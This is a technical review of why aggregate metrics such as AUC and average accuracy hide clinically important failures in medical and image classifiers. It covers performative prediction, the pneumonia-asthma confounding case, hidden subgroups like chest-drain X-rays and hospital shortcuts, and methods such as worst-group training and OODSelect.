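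The paper proves this for a simple setting in which the model uses one binary feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. If everyone used to get a treatment that helps both groups, and doctors now give it only to patients with a good predicted outcome, the AUC cannot fall, even though the patients who lose the treatment are worse off. Conversely, when a model leads doctors to start treating high-risk patients successfully, fewer of those patients die and the AUC can fall, so a hospital might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

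Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, is no better a test of usefulness. In the same setting, a model can be well calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changed no one's treatment, or changed it only where treatment did not affect the outcome.

Researchers call such predictions performative because making the prediction can change the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the effect as a distribution shift caused by deployment, and writes D(θ) for the distribution of cases after deployment of a model with parameters θ. A held-out test uses cases from before deployment, so it cannot measure performance on D(θ) if the model changes what doctors do. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives two clinical examples with opposite effects. A warning that a patient will probably return to hospital can prompt preventive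 care that keeps the patient at home, while a prediction of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment.

A model that accounts for its own influence doesn't remove the problem. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) reports simulations in which a model that allowed for the effect of its predictions could be far more accurate than one that didn't. But a deployed model that maximises accuracy may lead to too much or too little care, because a correctly predicted death counts as a success. The same model produced very different outcomes when the researchers changed the rule for turning its predictions into decisions.

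### Remedies and their limits

Caruana and colleagues recommend models that experts can read and edit. Theirs has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

where E[y] is the predicted probability of death and g converts it to log odds, the logarithm of the probability of death divided by the probability of survival. β₀ is a baseline. Each function f_j gives the contribution of one variable and can take any shape, and each f_ij gives the joint contribution of a pair. Experts can plot every function and redraw or delete any that look wrong. This cost no accuracy on the pneumonia data, where the model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a less readable method that combines many decision trees.

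The model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The original researchers had not recognised either problem, even though they had chosen readable models for safety. In a 2017 talk, Caruana argued that even an AUC of 0.95 on data from a million patients would not make a model safe to use unless a human expert could understand and edit it.

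Expert review is most likely to catch a relation with a surprising sign. If a condition triples the risk of death but better care reduces the increase to 20%, the model will show a slightly raised risk, and a reviewer will probably accept it. Larger models are also harder to review. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, but a similar model for predicting hospital readmission had more than 4,000, and the paper examined its predictions for just three patients.

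An expert who finds a wrong term must also decide what to replace it with. Deleting the asthma term makes asthma neutral, which is still wrong if asthma patients are in much greater danger at home. The hospital records don't contain the correct value. Removing the variable and retraining can also fail, because the new model can recover part of the pattern from related variables such as wheezing.

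Recording the treatment would let a developer estimate risk separately for home and hospital care. Cooper and colleagues planned to do this with data from another study that included both. The method needs enough similar patients in each group. If doctors never send asthma patients home, more data from that hospital won't show how those patients would fare there. Home treatment will also look too safe in the records if doctors send only the mildest cases home. Assigning patients to home or hospital at random would solve both problems, but Cooper and colleagues considered it unethical because some severely ill patients would be sent home.

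An ordinary model can get the sign of a treatment's effect wrong even when the records include the treatment. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the health records of four million people in the UK to predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. For a hypothetical 65-year-old woman with diabetes and raised blood pressure, the ordinary model predicted a risk of 17.68% with blood-pressure drugs and 15.32% without them. The drugs lower the risk, but people who take them tend to be at higher risk to begin with. The model still performed well on held-out records, scoring 0.869 on a measure similar to AUC.

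Sperrin and colleagues corrected the sign by fixing the drugs' effect at a value from earlier research. The predicted risk was then 12.79% with the drugs and 17.25% without. But when they assumed the woman had taken the drugs and returned three months later with lower blood pressure, the predictions fell to 11.05% and 14.96%. The model had counted the benefit twice, once for taking the drugs and again for the lower blood pressure they caused. Using her blood pressure from before treatment removed the inconsistency.

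The accuracy of causal models of this kind depends on the treatment effects that researchers put into them. The main evaluation assumed that these imported effects were correct. When Sperrin and colleagues tried to estimate the effects from the patient records, they came out reversed, which the researchers took as a sign of remaining confounding. The records therefore could not be used to check the imported effects independently, even though they covered four million patients.

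A more direct test is to measure what happens to patients when doctors use the model. Cooper and colleagues proposed giving randomly chosen clinicians access to the prediction tool and comparing their patients with those of clinicians without it. van Amsterdam and colleagues likewise recommend randomising caregivers instead of patients. Such a trial does not require anyone to send a patient home against a doctor's judgement. But its main result is usually an average over all patients, which could again hide harm to a small group such as asthma patients.

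## Chest X-ray classifiers: subgroups that nobody had labelled

A hospital can check how accurate a model is for asthma patients because it records who has asthma, but many other properties that affect accuracy are not recorded. One example is whether a patient has a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A model for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays was much more accurate for patients who already had a drain than for patients who didn't. Its overall score hid the lower accuracy for patients without a drain, who still needed treatment.

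Hidden stratification occurs when a dataset contains unrecognised subsets of cases that affect how a model learns or performs. A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that differ in appearance, position and danger, but a test that uses only that label treats them alike. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) describe this problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, and Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues published the study under the same title in 2020.

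### The chest-drain study

The images came from a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays of 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took a neural network already trained on this collection, and a radiologist looked through examples of its errors. Many of the collapsed lungs the network missed were in patients without a drain. A radiologist then labelled the collapsed-lung cases in the test set by whether a drain was visible.

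| Collapsed-lung cases | Share of cases | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| All | 100% | 0.87 | |

The overall AUC of 0.87 closely matched the published result for a well-known model. Anyone who relied on that figure would have overestimated how well the network would work in an emergency department, where patients with a collapsed lung usually haven't been treated yet. A collapsed lung can be fatal if untreated but is usually harmless once treated.

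The exact size of the gap is less certain. If all three AUCs were calculated with the same patients without a collapsed lung, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the AUCs for cases with and without a drain, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91. The reported figure is 0.87, and the 2019 paper has no description of which patients were used for each figure. The precision figures also exaggerate the difference if the same false alarms counted against both groups. With four times as many drain cases, a network that detected the same share of cases in each group and had a precision of 0.90 on the drain cases would have a precision of only 0.69 on the cases without drains.

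A chest drain is strong evidence that a doctor has already diagnosed a collapsed lung, so a network can score well by detecting drains. As with the pneumonia patients who had asthma, treatment had affected the data in a way the model could use to predict the label. Testing at another hospital might not reveal the problem, because doctors there use drains too.

A later study shows that a detector need not fail in this way. In *BMJ Open* in 2021, Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues reported testing a network that looks for up to 124 findings on a chest X-ray. Its AUC was 0.981 for ordinary collapsed lungs. The researchers counted a difference of more than 0.05 in AUC as clinically significant, and they found the network's performance statistically non-inferior in every subgroup they examined, though this result does not extend to subgroups they did not examine.

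### Models that recognise the hospital

An X-ray can also contain clues about where it came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. In the Mount Sinai set, 34.2% of images were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% in the NIH set and 1.0% in the Indiana set. Most of the Mount Sinai images were of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the labelling software there also counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as possible.

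Zech and colleagues trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They then measured each network's AUC on images kept out of training.

| Test images | Trained on NIH | Trained on Mount Sinai | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.717 | 0.733 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.695 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | 0.773 | 0.862 | 0.931 |
| Indiana | 0.725 | 0.756 | 0.815 |

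The network trained on both hospitals scored far better than the others on the pooled images, but within each hospital it was about as good as the network trained there alone. At a threshold that caught 95% of pneumonia cases in the pooled images, it cleared 71% of the patients without pneumonia. When the researchers set a separate threshold to catch 95% of cases at each hospital, it cleared 45% of patients without pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 23% at NIH.

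A separate network, trained to identify the hospital from an X-ray, was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai ones. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its source.

Restricting a model to one hospital might not remove such clues. Another network perfectly distinguished Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with inverted colours. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could gain accuracy by recognising the machine.

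### How a pooled AUC can exceed every subgroup's

Unlike overall accuracy, pooled AUC can lie above or below every subgroup's figure. Suppose that hospital g has P_g patients with the disease and N_g without it, and that the totals are P and N. Let A_gh be the probability that a diseased patient from hospital g scores higher than a healthy patient from hospital h. Then

AUC = Σ_g Σ_h (P_g N_h / PN) A_gh

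When g and h are the same, the term is that hospital's own AUC. The other terms compare patients from different hospitals, and a model can get many of those comparisons right just by recognising the hospital.

Suppose hospital A has 100 diseased and 100 healthy patients, while hospital B has 10 diseased and 190 healthy. A model scores every patient at hospital A higher than any patient at hospital B, but ranks patients within each hospital at random.

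| Diseased patient from | Healthy patient from | Pairs | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| A | B | 19,000 | 19,000 |
| B | A | 1,000 | 0 |
| B | B | 1,900 | 950 |
| All | All | 31,900 | 24,950 |

The pooled AUC is 24,950 / 31,900 = 0.78, although the model is no better than chance within either hospital. Most pairs consist of a diseased patient from A and a healthy one from B, and the model orders all of these correctly without having learned anything about the disease.

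If pneumonia was as common in the NIH and Mount Sinai test images as in the full collections, about 73% of the pairs used to compute the pooled AUC compared a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia to an NIH patient without it, and only 25% compared patients from the same hospital. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861. The published figures imply that the jointly trained network correctly ordered roughly 98% of the pairs from different hospitals, which explains how its pooled AUC reached 0.931 when its AUC within each hospital was no higher than 0.805.

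To test whether networks learn to use the hospital in this way, Zech and colleagues built datasets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, in which 5% of patients had pneumonia. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the trained network had an AUC of 0.739 on the pooled test images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When pneumonia affected 9.9% of Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of NIH patients, the pooled AUC rose to 0.899, while the Indiana AUC was 0.641. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the drop from 0.732 to 0.641 is uncertain. But the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is much too large to be chance, and it appeared only when pneumonia rates differed between Mount Sinai and NIH.

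### Searching for unlabelled subgroups

Once someone suspects that the hospital matters, checking is easy, because the source of each image is usually on record. Chest drains were harder to check for because someone first had to notice them. A reviewer can find such a subgroup by recognising a pattern in the errors, but a rare but dangerous subgroup may contribute too few errors for a pattern to appear.

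Experts can instead list the subgroups in advance and label the test set accordingly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone. A network trained to separate normal from abnormal X-rays of upper limbs had an AUC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with surgical hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Hardware appeared in 11% of abnormal images and joint disease in 43%, so rarity alone doesn't make a subgroup hard. Metal is easy to see, whereas joint disease can be subtle, and the dataset's labels had missed 40% of joint disease cases.

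Clustering requires no list of subgroups. A trained network converts each image into a set of numbers, called features, before it makes a prediction. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used the standard k-means algorithm to sort the collapsed-lung images into groups with similar features, then compared groups with high and low error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of images in the high-error group and 84% in the low-error group, so a radiologist comparing the two would have had a good chance of spotting the pattern. The method helped little on the upper-limb X-rays because the two groups contained almost equal shares of images with hardware.

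Newer methods, known as slice discovery or subgroup discovery, search for coherent groups of images on which a model does unusually well or badly. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) used a modified version of one such method, DOMINO. A separate network, trained on ordinary photographs, first converts each medical image into a set of numbers. The algorithm then divides the images into 15 subgroups with similar numbers and similar predictions from the classifier. The researchers defined the subgroups on one set of images, which required no diagnoses, and then used diagnoses to measure accuracy on another set.

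They first tested the method on X-rays to which they had added two kinds of artificial mark, each linked to the disease label in the training data. They treated one mark as known and the other, an imitation hospital tag, as hidden. Splitting the images by the known mark did not reveal the larger gap in accuracy that the tag caused. The subgroups that the algorithm discovered showed this gap, even though it had no labels for either mark.

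The task on real chest X-rays was to detect an enlarged heart. Accuracy was about 90% on most of the subgroups the method discovered, but the method consistently found some with accuracy below 60%. Splitting the same images by 20 recorded attributes, including age and sex, revealed no group with accuracy that low. In a dataset of skin lesions, accuracy on one discovered subgroup was only 5%.

The subgroup with 5% accuracy contained 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, so the classifier must have wrongly flagged at least about 680 of the benign lesions as malignant. The algorithm used the classifier's predictions to form the subgroups, so it may have grouped these images partly because the classifier had flagged them. Malignant lesions are rare, so almost any group of flagged images will contain mostly false alarms. The subgroup would still be useful if its lesions share a visible property,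 and the discovered subgroups did match properties such as colour and area well. But a doctor would have to identify that property before anyone could tell which future patients are affected.

Two papers explain why neither metadata nor clustering can be relied on alone. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), clinically important failures do not always correspond to the metadata most readily available to developers. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points to a weakness in clustering by a model's own features. Training encourages a network to ignore differences that don't matter for the task, such as how a machine processes an image. If such a difference still affects accuracy, the features may contain too little information about it for the clusters to reveal it.

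Clustering can also find the wrong property. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a classifier to detect cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, which had different colour tints. They then clustered maps of the parts of each image that had influenced the prediction, hoping to separate the images by tint. The algorithm instead picked out a few images with a black bar across them. They tested nine versions of five image datasets and obtained usable group labels for only five of the nine versions, even after extensive tuning and inspection by eye.

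### Training for the worst group

If developers do find a subgroup and label it, they can use worst-group training, the method that Sagawa and colleagues applied to Waterbirds, the photographs of birds on new backgrounds. It chooses the model's parameters θ to achieve

min_θ max_g R_g(θ)

where R_g is now the expected loss in group g. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and increases it when that group's loss is high, so later training steps concentrate on the groups that are doing badly.

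Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, describes a way to improve the worst group without group labels. Kumar's idea is that a trained network classifies most Waterbirds images by their background but has to memorise the few that break this rule, and that these memorised answers should be more fragile. Kumar therefore blurred every training image and recorded whether the network's prediction changed. It changed for about 70% of the images in which bird and background didn't match, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water.

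Kumar then split the images of each type of bird by whether their predictions had changed, and retrained the network with all four groups appearing equally often.

| | Standard training | Groups found by blurring | True group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy over all test images | 85.8% | 88.9% | 92.3% |

The method achieved about four-fifths of the improvement that true labels gave, even though only 169 of the 462 images it flagged belonged to the mismatched groups. Giving extra weight to an ordinary image does little harm, so flagging one by mistake matters less here than missing an image from the mismatched groups.

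These figures come from one run on one dataset, and Kumar did not compare the method with other published ones or test other amounts of blur. Waterbirds may also suit the method unusually well, because blurring removes the fine detail of a bird but leaves the colour of the water or forest behind it. A chest drain is a thin tube, so blurring an X-ray could remove the misleading clue. Predictions for patients with drains might then be the most likely to change, and retraining would give extra weight to the wrong group.

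Worst-group training can also neglect a group that developers leave out. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that, however a population is divided into two or more groups, one of two things is true when at least one of those groups is left out. Either ordinary training was already optimal for the worst of the remaining groups, or some model that is optimal by that measure does worse on the omitted group than the ordinarily trained model. The theorem doesn't imply that every omitted group suffers, but a developer who applies worst-group training to the age and sex groups in a hospital's records has no guarantee that patients without chest drains will benefit.

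Gourabathina and colleagues propose a method that needs no group labels. It finds the directions in a network's features where the network's errors concentrate, and corrects predictions only along those directions. When the researchers used no group labels for training or selection, the method had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets. On intensive-care records, it improved on ordinary training's 72.1% by 6.1 percentage points, but on a registry of heart patients the gain was only 0.9 points.

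### Choosing a model with two images per group

Several methods that train without group labels still use them to decide when to stop training or which settings to keep. One is Just Train Twice, which trains a model, then trains again with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong. When Gourabathina and colleagues withheld group labels from these decisions too, on the heart-patient registry, the method did substantially worse than ordinary training.

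Developers normally make these choices with a validation set, which is separate from the training and test sets. A rare group will be rare there too. Delzer and Bender deliberately created this situation with most of their datasets, using 800 training images and 200 validation images. Each rare group had only eight training images and two validation images. Their test sets were much larger, so they could check how far the validation scores could be trusted.

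On one version of the tissue dataset, the ordinarily trained model classified 198 of the 200 validation images correctly. The two it got wrong were the only images in one rare group, so its accuracy was 0% in that group and 100% in the other three, averaging 75.0% with each group weighted equally. On the test set, which had 1,700 images per group, the same average was 55.3%. If accuracy in the two common groups was still close to 100%, it averaged only about 11% in the two rare groups. The perfect validation score in the other rare group was probably luck.

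The validation score was higher than the test score in five of the nine dataset versions, by almost 20 points on the tissue images. It was lower in the other four, but never by more than about three points.

Such noisy scores make it hard to choose between models. Suppose one model is right on 80% of a rare group and another on 60%, and their errors are independent. On two validation images, the better model scores higher only 46% of the time. They tie 39% of the time, and the worse model scores higher the other 15%. With more candidates, a poor one is more likely to score well by chance. If a developer tries 20 settings that each give an accuracy of 30% on the group, the chance that at least one gets both images right is about 85%.

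Delzer and Bender consider selection under these conditions inherently unreliable, and their results support this. In one experiment with photos of smiling and unsmiling faces, they retrained the last layer of a network on equal numbers of images from each group and kept the version with the best validation score. Its average accuracy across the groups on the test set was 58.2%, down from 59.4% before retraining. Some other methods did better with imperfect automatic group labels than with the true ones, and the researchers think this is most likely because the validation groups were tiny.

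With ground-truth labels, the corrections could still help a lot. On the same version of the tissue dataset, worst-group training raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 53.9%, and the best method reached 68.7%. The researchers could measure these gains only because the test set had 1,700 images in each group, and a developer with 1,000 images in total could not make the same check.

More validation images from the rare group would make selection more reliable. For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard error falls from 28 percentage points with two images to 4 points with 100. If the group makes up 1% of the data, a random sample would need about 10,000 labelled images to include 100 from the group. Collecting them deliberately would take far fewer labels, but the developer would have to know already what to look for.

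## Image classifiers in new settings: better models that do worse on part of the data

Developers often have no labelled cases from the place where customers will use a model, so they choose the model that scores best on in-distribution data, which come from the same source as the training data. This works only if the models rank in the same order on out-of-distribution data, which come from a different source. Large experiments suggest that they usually do, at least on average over a whole new dataset. But Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, 2025) found large parts of such datasets where models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to do worse.

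### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from the training source and on data from another source, and plotted one against the other. On many pairs of datasets the points lay close to a line of the form

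Φ⁻¹(A_out) ≈ a Φ⁻¹(A_in) + b

where A_in is in-distribution accuracy, A_out is out-of-distribution accuracy, and a and b are constants for that pair of datasets. The function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that accuracies of 50%, 84% and 97.7% are equally far apart.

For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected test set. For 162 models tested on satellite images from later years, it accounted for 98.4%. Accuracy on the new data could be well below in-distribution accuracy, but the models' ranking barely changed. Training for longer or on more data moved a model along the line.

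According to Salaudeen and colleagues, researchers have often taken this pattern, known as accuracy on the line, as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare. A model that gains in-distribution accuracy from a spurious correlation should lose accuracy elsewhere, so if such models were common, the points should not form a rising line.

Miller and colleagues were more cautious, because they had also found exceptions. One was Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance level) to 95% on images from a new hospital. Another was CIFAR-10 images with random noise added. They answered "No" to the question of whether researchers should work only on in-distribution accuracy.

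### How a rising average can hide a decline

Better models can do worse on part of a dataset while their average improves. Suppose a developer trains three models at one hospital and tests them on 1,000 patients from another. All three are right about every patient in group A. The better models do worse in group B, but they improve enough in group C to raise their average.

| | Accuracy at first hospital | Group A (700 patients) | Group B (100) | Group C (200) | All 1,000 | A and B together (800) |
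|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 700 right | 70 right | 100 right | 87.0% | 96.3% |
| Model 2 | 85% | 700 right | 60 right | 130 right | 89.0% | 95.0% |
| Model 3 | 90% | 700 right | 50 right | 160 right | 91.0% | 93.8% |

Accuracy at the second hospital rises from 87% to 91% overall but falls from 70% to 50% in group B. This can't be a Simpson's reversal, because all the models are tested on the same patients.

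The last column of the table matters for interpreting the real results. The better models do worse on groups A and B combined, which contain 80% of the patients, but only the 100 patients in group B cause the decline. The models don't differ on group A, so including it makes the subset larger without changing the direction of the trend.

### How OODSelect searches for a subset

Slice discovery looks for groups of similar images on which one model does badly. Salaudeen and colleagues' OODSelect algorithm instead compares many models and looks for a set of cases on which those with higher in-distribution accuracy tend to have lower accuracy. It needs the correct label for each case but no other information about the case.

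The researchers first train between 710 and 4,200 models on each dataset, varying the network architecture, starting weights and training settings. They measure each model's in-distribution accuracy, run it on every out-of-distribution case and record the results in a table Z, where Z_ij is 1 if model i got case j right and 0 otherwise.

They then fix a subset size S. If s_j is 1 for a case in the subset and 0 for any other case, model i's accuracy on the subset is

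A_i(s) = (1/S) Σ_j Z_ij s_j

The aim is to find the subset where the models' accuracies have the lowest Pearson correlation, r, with their in-distribution accuracies, both measured on the probit scale. Pearson correlation ranges from −1, when the points lie exactly on a falling line, to +1, when they lie exactly on a rising line.

There are far too many possible subsets to check one by one. The algorithm therefore lets each s_j take any value between 0 and 1, and adjusts all the values in small steps to reduce

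r(A_in, A(s)) + λ (S − Σ_j s_j)²

The λ term penalizes totals far from the chosen size. The method may miss the best subset, and a subset with a negative correlation may not exist. The researchers repeated the search for many sizes and treated correlations between −0.3 and 0.3 as weak.

### What the search found

In the chest X-ray experiment, the researchers trained 1,800 models on four image collections to detect whether an X-ray showed any abnormal finding. They tested the models on 71,433 images from a fifth collection, which came from a single institution. The correlation was 0.86 across all the images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (77%).

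Another 2,980 models learned to identify animals in pictures from automatic cameras at three locations. At a fourth location, the correlation was 0.89 across all 6,122 images but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000. The reversal was much smaller in PACS, where models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons classified sketches. Only about 6% of the sketches formed a subset with a correlation as low as −0.3.

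For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset the researchers listed with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. The figures come from their appendix, which gives −0.46 instead of −0.60 for the 55,000 X-rays. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it much less.

| Test data | All cases: correlation | Subset size | Subset: correlation | Subset: rank correlation |
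|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Toxic online comments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Everyday photographs (VLCS) | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue images, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camera-trap animals | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
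| Sketches (PACS) | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The X-ray result is much stronger on smaller subsets because larger ones have to include more images on which better models do better. With 30,000 images, both kinds of correlation are −0.99.

Salaudeen and colleagues report that their conclusions don't change when they use rank correlation. This holds for the X-rays and the online comments, but not for hospital 5 or the sketches, where the rank correlation is positive. Probably most of the better models there did no worse on the subset, and a minority of unusual models produced the negative figure. The −0.77 for 1,000 camera-trap images is also not robust, since the rank correlation was only −0.22, with a standard error of 0.18. The researchers warn that the PACS subset may be too small or noisy to be informative.

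### Could the search have created the pattern?

A search through thousands of cases can find some on which the better models did worse by chance. The researchers' main safeguard was to test each subset on models that had not been used to find it. They used a random 60% of the models to find the subsets, 20% to choose between versions of the search, and the remaining 20% to calculate the final correlation. A pattern that arose by chance in the first 60% should not recur in the final 20%.

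Different sets could still contain closely related models, such as two sizes of the same network. The researchers therefore repeated the test with whole families of architectures kept in separate sets, so that no family used in the search appeared in the final test. This changed the strength of the correlations but not the conclusions. Their example is the chest X-ray data, where the effect was already strongest.

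The subset's size alone does not explain the result, because 55,000 X-rays chosen at random gave a correlation of 0.84, almost the same as the full set.

To test whether OODSelect simply collects difficult cases, the researchers compared its subsets with the cases that the models most often got wrong. For the 1,000 hardest X-rays the correlation was 0.00, probably because almost no model got any of them right, so the models' scores barely differed. The check is less reassuring for hospital 5, where picking the hardest images produced a clearer reversal, by rank, than the search did. The 2,500 hardest tissue images there had a rank correlation of −0.74, while the OODSelect subset of the same size had one of +0.26.

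Wrong labels are harder to rule out. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and models' errors have nothing to do with which labels are wrong. A model that correctly judges 90% of patients will disagree with 90% of the wrong labels, and each disagreement counts as an error. It will therefore score 10% on the mislabelled cases, while a model that correctly judges 70% of patients will score 30%. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the comparison with the hardest cases shows they have not mistaken label noise for spurious correlations. But weaker models would sometimes match a wrong label by mistake, so mislabelled cases need not be among the hardest.

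The results are consistent with those of Miller and colleagues, who proposed a simple mathematical model of why accuracies fall on a line. In that model, the line appears when the change in the data is unrelated to the models under test, and it can break down when an adversary who knows the models chooses the change. OODSelect also chooses cases based on how models perform on them. Its subsets show that a bad mix of cases is possible, but not that any particular hospital has one.

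As with the two versions of the camera system, though, a different mix could change which model is best. If another clinic in the invented example had 200 patients in group B and 100 in group C, Model 1 would be right about 890 of its 1,000 patients and Model 3 about 880.

### What the subsets have in common

A hospital could use this finding directly if it knew which patients belonged to the subset. The search doesn't provide a rule for identifying them, because it selects individual cases based on which models classified them correctly. The researchers therefore looked for properties the selected cases shared.

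The X-rays came with clinical and demographic records. A category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs appeared in 68% of the selected images, compared with 61% of all images. Sex, race and the presence of medical devices also differed significantly. With tens of thousands of images, even a small difference can be statistically significant, and a rise from 61% to 68% is not enough to identify the patients at risk. In the camera-trap data, the selected images included infrared pictures and partly hidden bobcats, while the omitted images included bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight.

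Most of the datasets had no such records, so the researchers asked AI models to caption the images and propose descriptions that fitted the selected cases better than the training data. The results were unreliable. The descriptions for the PACS sketches included "extreme weather conditions", and one for a set of everyday photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people was "x-ray or radiographic". Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that the method was inconsistent, and add that people may be unable to see or describe some features that models rely on.

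They offer as further evidence of coherence that the subsets shared more cases than random selections would, even though they ran the search separately for each size. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the searches used the same models and objective and so would tend to pick the same cases even if those cases had no visible property in common.

The results also did not carry over to vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text and can classify a dataset's images without training on it. Across these models, higher in-distribution accuracy went with higher accuracy on the selected subsets. The weakest correlations were 0.62 for the everyday photographs and 0.94 for the chest X-rays.

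Salaudeen and colleagues caution against concluding that vision-language models are immune to spurious correlations. The "in-distribution" data and the selected cases may not resemble what these models were trained on, or the models may have already seen both, since many of the datasets are public. But the result does suggest that a subset's reversal depends on the models' training data and isn't a fixed property of the images. A developer who switches to a vision-language model would need to search for such subsets again, and the original search used up to 4,200 models for a single dataset.

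### What "worst model" means

In MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the best model on average could be "the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". These percentages match the subset sizes the paper lists for PACS and the chest X-rays. The experiment doesn't show that the best X-ray model fails on up to three-quarters of patients.

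A negative correlation describes how accuracy changes from one model to another, not how high it is. In the invented example, Model 3 is the worst of the three on 80% of the patients but still gets 93.8% of those patients right. The limit on masking from the first section also applies. If a model is wrong on 20% of all the X-rays, its error rate on a subset with 77% of them cannot exceed 20% / 77% = 26%, even if all its errors are in that subset.

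The best model is not necessarily the worst on the subset, because a correlation of −0.60 accounts for only 36% of the variation between models. Even when the best model has the lowest accuracy on the subset as a whole, it may do as well as the others on most of the patients in it, as in group A.

Some models scored near or below chance on the selected camera-trap images, while all the models did better than chance on the selected tissue images. For a safety decision, the candidate model's accuracy on the subset matters more than the correlation, because it shows how often that model would be wrong.

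In the preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that the positive correlation is often an artefact of pooling unlike cases, but in the abstract published by the NeurIPS conference, they wrote only that it "can be" one. The evidence supports the weaker wording, because the size of the effect varied widely and two of the seven reversals depended on the type of correlation.

### When better models do worse on the whole test set

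In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases where higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower accuracy on all the out-of-distribution data, not just a subset of it. They were responding partly to a large study by Wenzel and colleagues, which had reported no such trade-off.

Their main experiment used Camelyon17. They took ten networks that other researchers had trained on it from different random starting points, and retrained only the last layer of each. Varying this layer's random starting point and the number of passes through the training data, from one to ten, gave 1,000 models. A second method, which trains 24 versions of the last layer together and penalises them for relying on the same features, produced a much wider range of models.

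Among models built on the same original network, those with higher in-distribution accuracy were often less accurate at the new hospital. The wider range of models made this pattern clearer. In some cases, as in-distribution accuracy increased, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell.

Teney and colleagues then showed how an evaluator could miss this. When they kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the falling pattern disappeared. The models had almost the same in-distribution accuracy but very different accuracies at the new hospital. Studies that keep only models with near-maximal in-distribution scores can miss a trade-off in the same way, because they discard the models that could reveal it.

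The choice of models probably also explains some of the disagreement about Camelyon17. Miller and colleagues found no precise trend there, Teney and colleagues found a falling trend, and Salaudeen and colleagues found correlations of 0.99 and 0.80 for two hospitals. A set of models that includes some very poor ones can have a strong positive correlation even if the ranking among the good models, which developers normally choose from, is unreliable.

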